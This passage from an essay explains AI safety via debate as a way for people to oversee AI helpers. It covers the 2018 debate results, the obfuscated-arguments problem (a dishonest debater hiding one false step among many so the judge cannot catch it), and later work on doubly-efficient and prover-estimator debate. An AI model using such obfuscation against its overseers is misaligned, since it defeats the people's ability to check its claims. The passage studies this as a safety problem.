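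Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this in 2018, in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in short, alternating statements, and a person decides who has won. The paper measures the method's power by the problems that a judge limited to polynomial time could settle. Without help, the judge can settle problems solvable in polynomial time. With one untrusted adviser who supplies evidence to check, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two opposing debaters who both play optimally, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time with any known method.

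The reason is that a debate follows one path through a tree of possibilities. The earlier principal wants a chess position from which it could force a win. If a game may last at most 80 more moves, with 30 options per move, there are about 10^118 ways to continue, far too many to examine. But if two perfect players play the position out, one trying to win and the other to prevent it, the judge only has to follow at most 80 moves to see who succeeds. A debate about the tree of consultations would work similarly. One debater states the answers the first copy would receive, the other picks the answer it disputes, and they go down a level. After ten levels they reach a question that one person can answer in a day, though the tree contains 1.1 billion copies.

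Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels, each to support a different digit. But the debaters could see the whole picture, and there was little room for misleading arguments.

The theorem assumes that the judge answers the small questions at the end of the path reliably. It also may not cover everything a principal cares about. One participant in the discussion of Demski's commentary thought it quite possible that people, given enough time for philosophy, could identify important features of a plan that lie outside PSPACE.

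The assumption of optimal play is a bigger problem for a helper of limited size. An honest debater may need to explore the whole tree to choose the right move at each point, which is the calculation nobody could do to begin with.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debaters with limited computing power may be unable to expose a false argument even when they know that its conclusion is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a claim with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater has to choose one step to attack, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The judge can't reject every long argument whose steps are hard to check, because some correct arguments look the same.

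Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras address part of the difficulty in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They consider questions that a computation could settle if it could consult human judgement along the way. The honest debater does only about as much work as this computation takes, even if its opponent can do exponentially more. The judge does much less work than either debater.

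A simplified version shows how this is possible. One debater states the result of a computation with a billion steps and says what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the other debater disagrees with the result, it says which half contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half. After 30 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it. An honest debater always knows which half to choose because it has run the computation.

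Human judgement can vary from one occasion to the next, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat judgements as probabilities. They then have to assume that the computation isn't too sensitive to those probabilities. If each one changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K × ε. The debate requires more computation as K grows. With K = 5, an error of 0.01 in each judgement's probability could shift the final probability by at most 0.05.

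These results move work from the judge to the debaters. They are useful when the helper has done a calculation that the principal can't check, but they don't give the helper a way to do a calculation that exceeds its abilities. Neither the helper nor the principal can write out three million years of consultation. If the helper reaches its answer by a shortcut or hunch instead, there may be no complete record of steps for the debaters to divide.

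*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers debaters who have to rely on estimates. A prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover may then say that a probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator needs only probabilities that the prover can't improve on, much as a logical inductor needs prices that no quick trader can exploit, so it doesn't have to find the false step. For the argument with 1,000 steps, it can give each step a probability of 0.999. The prover can't tell which estimate is wrong, and the small doubts add up to one expected error, which is enough for the estimator to withhold support from a conclusion that needs every step.

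Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with computing power comparable to its opponent's if the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. For example, an argument from 1,000 independent measurements is stable if 600 of them would be enough, whereas one that fails if any of its 1,000 uncertain steps fails is unstable. An honest helper might therefore be right about what its principal would conclude after ideal reflection and still lose the debate, because every argument it can find is a long chain of uncertain steps.
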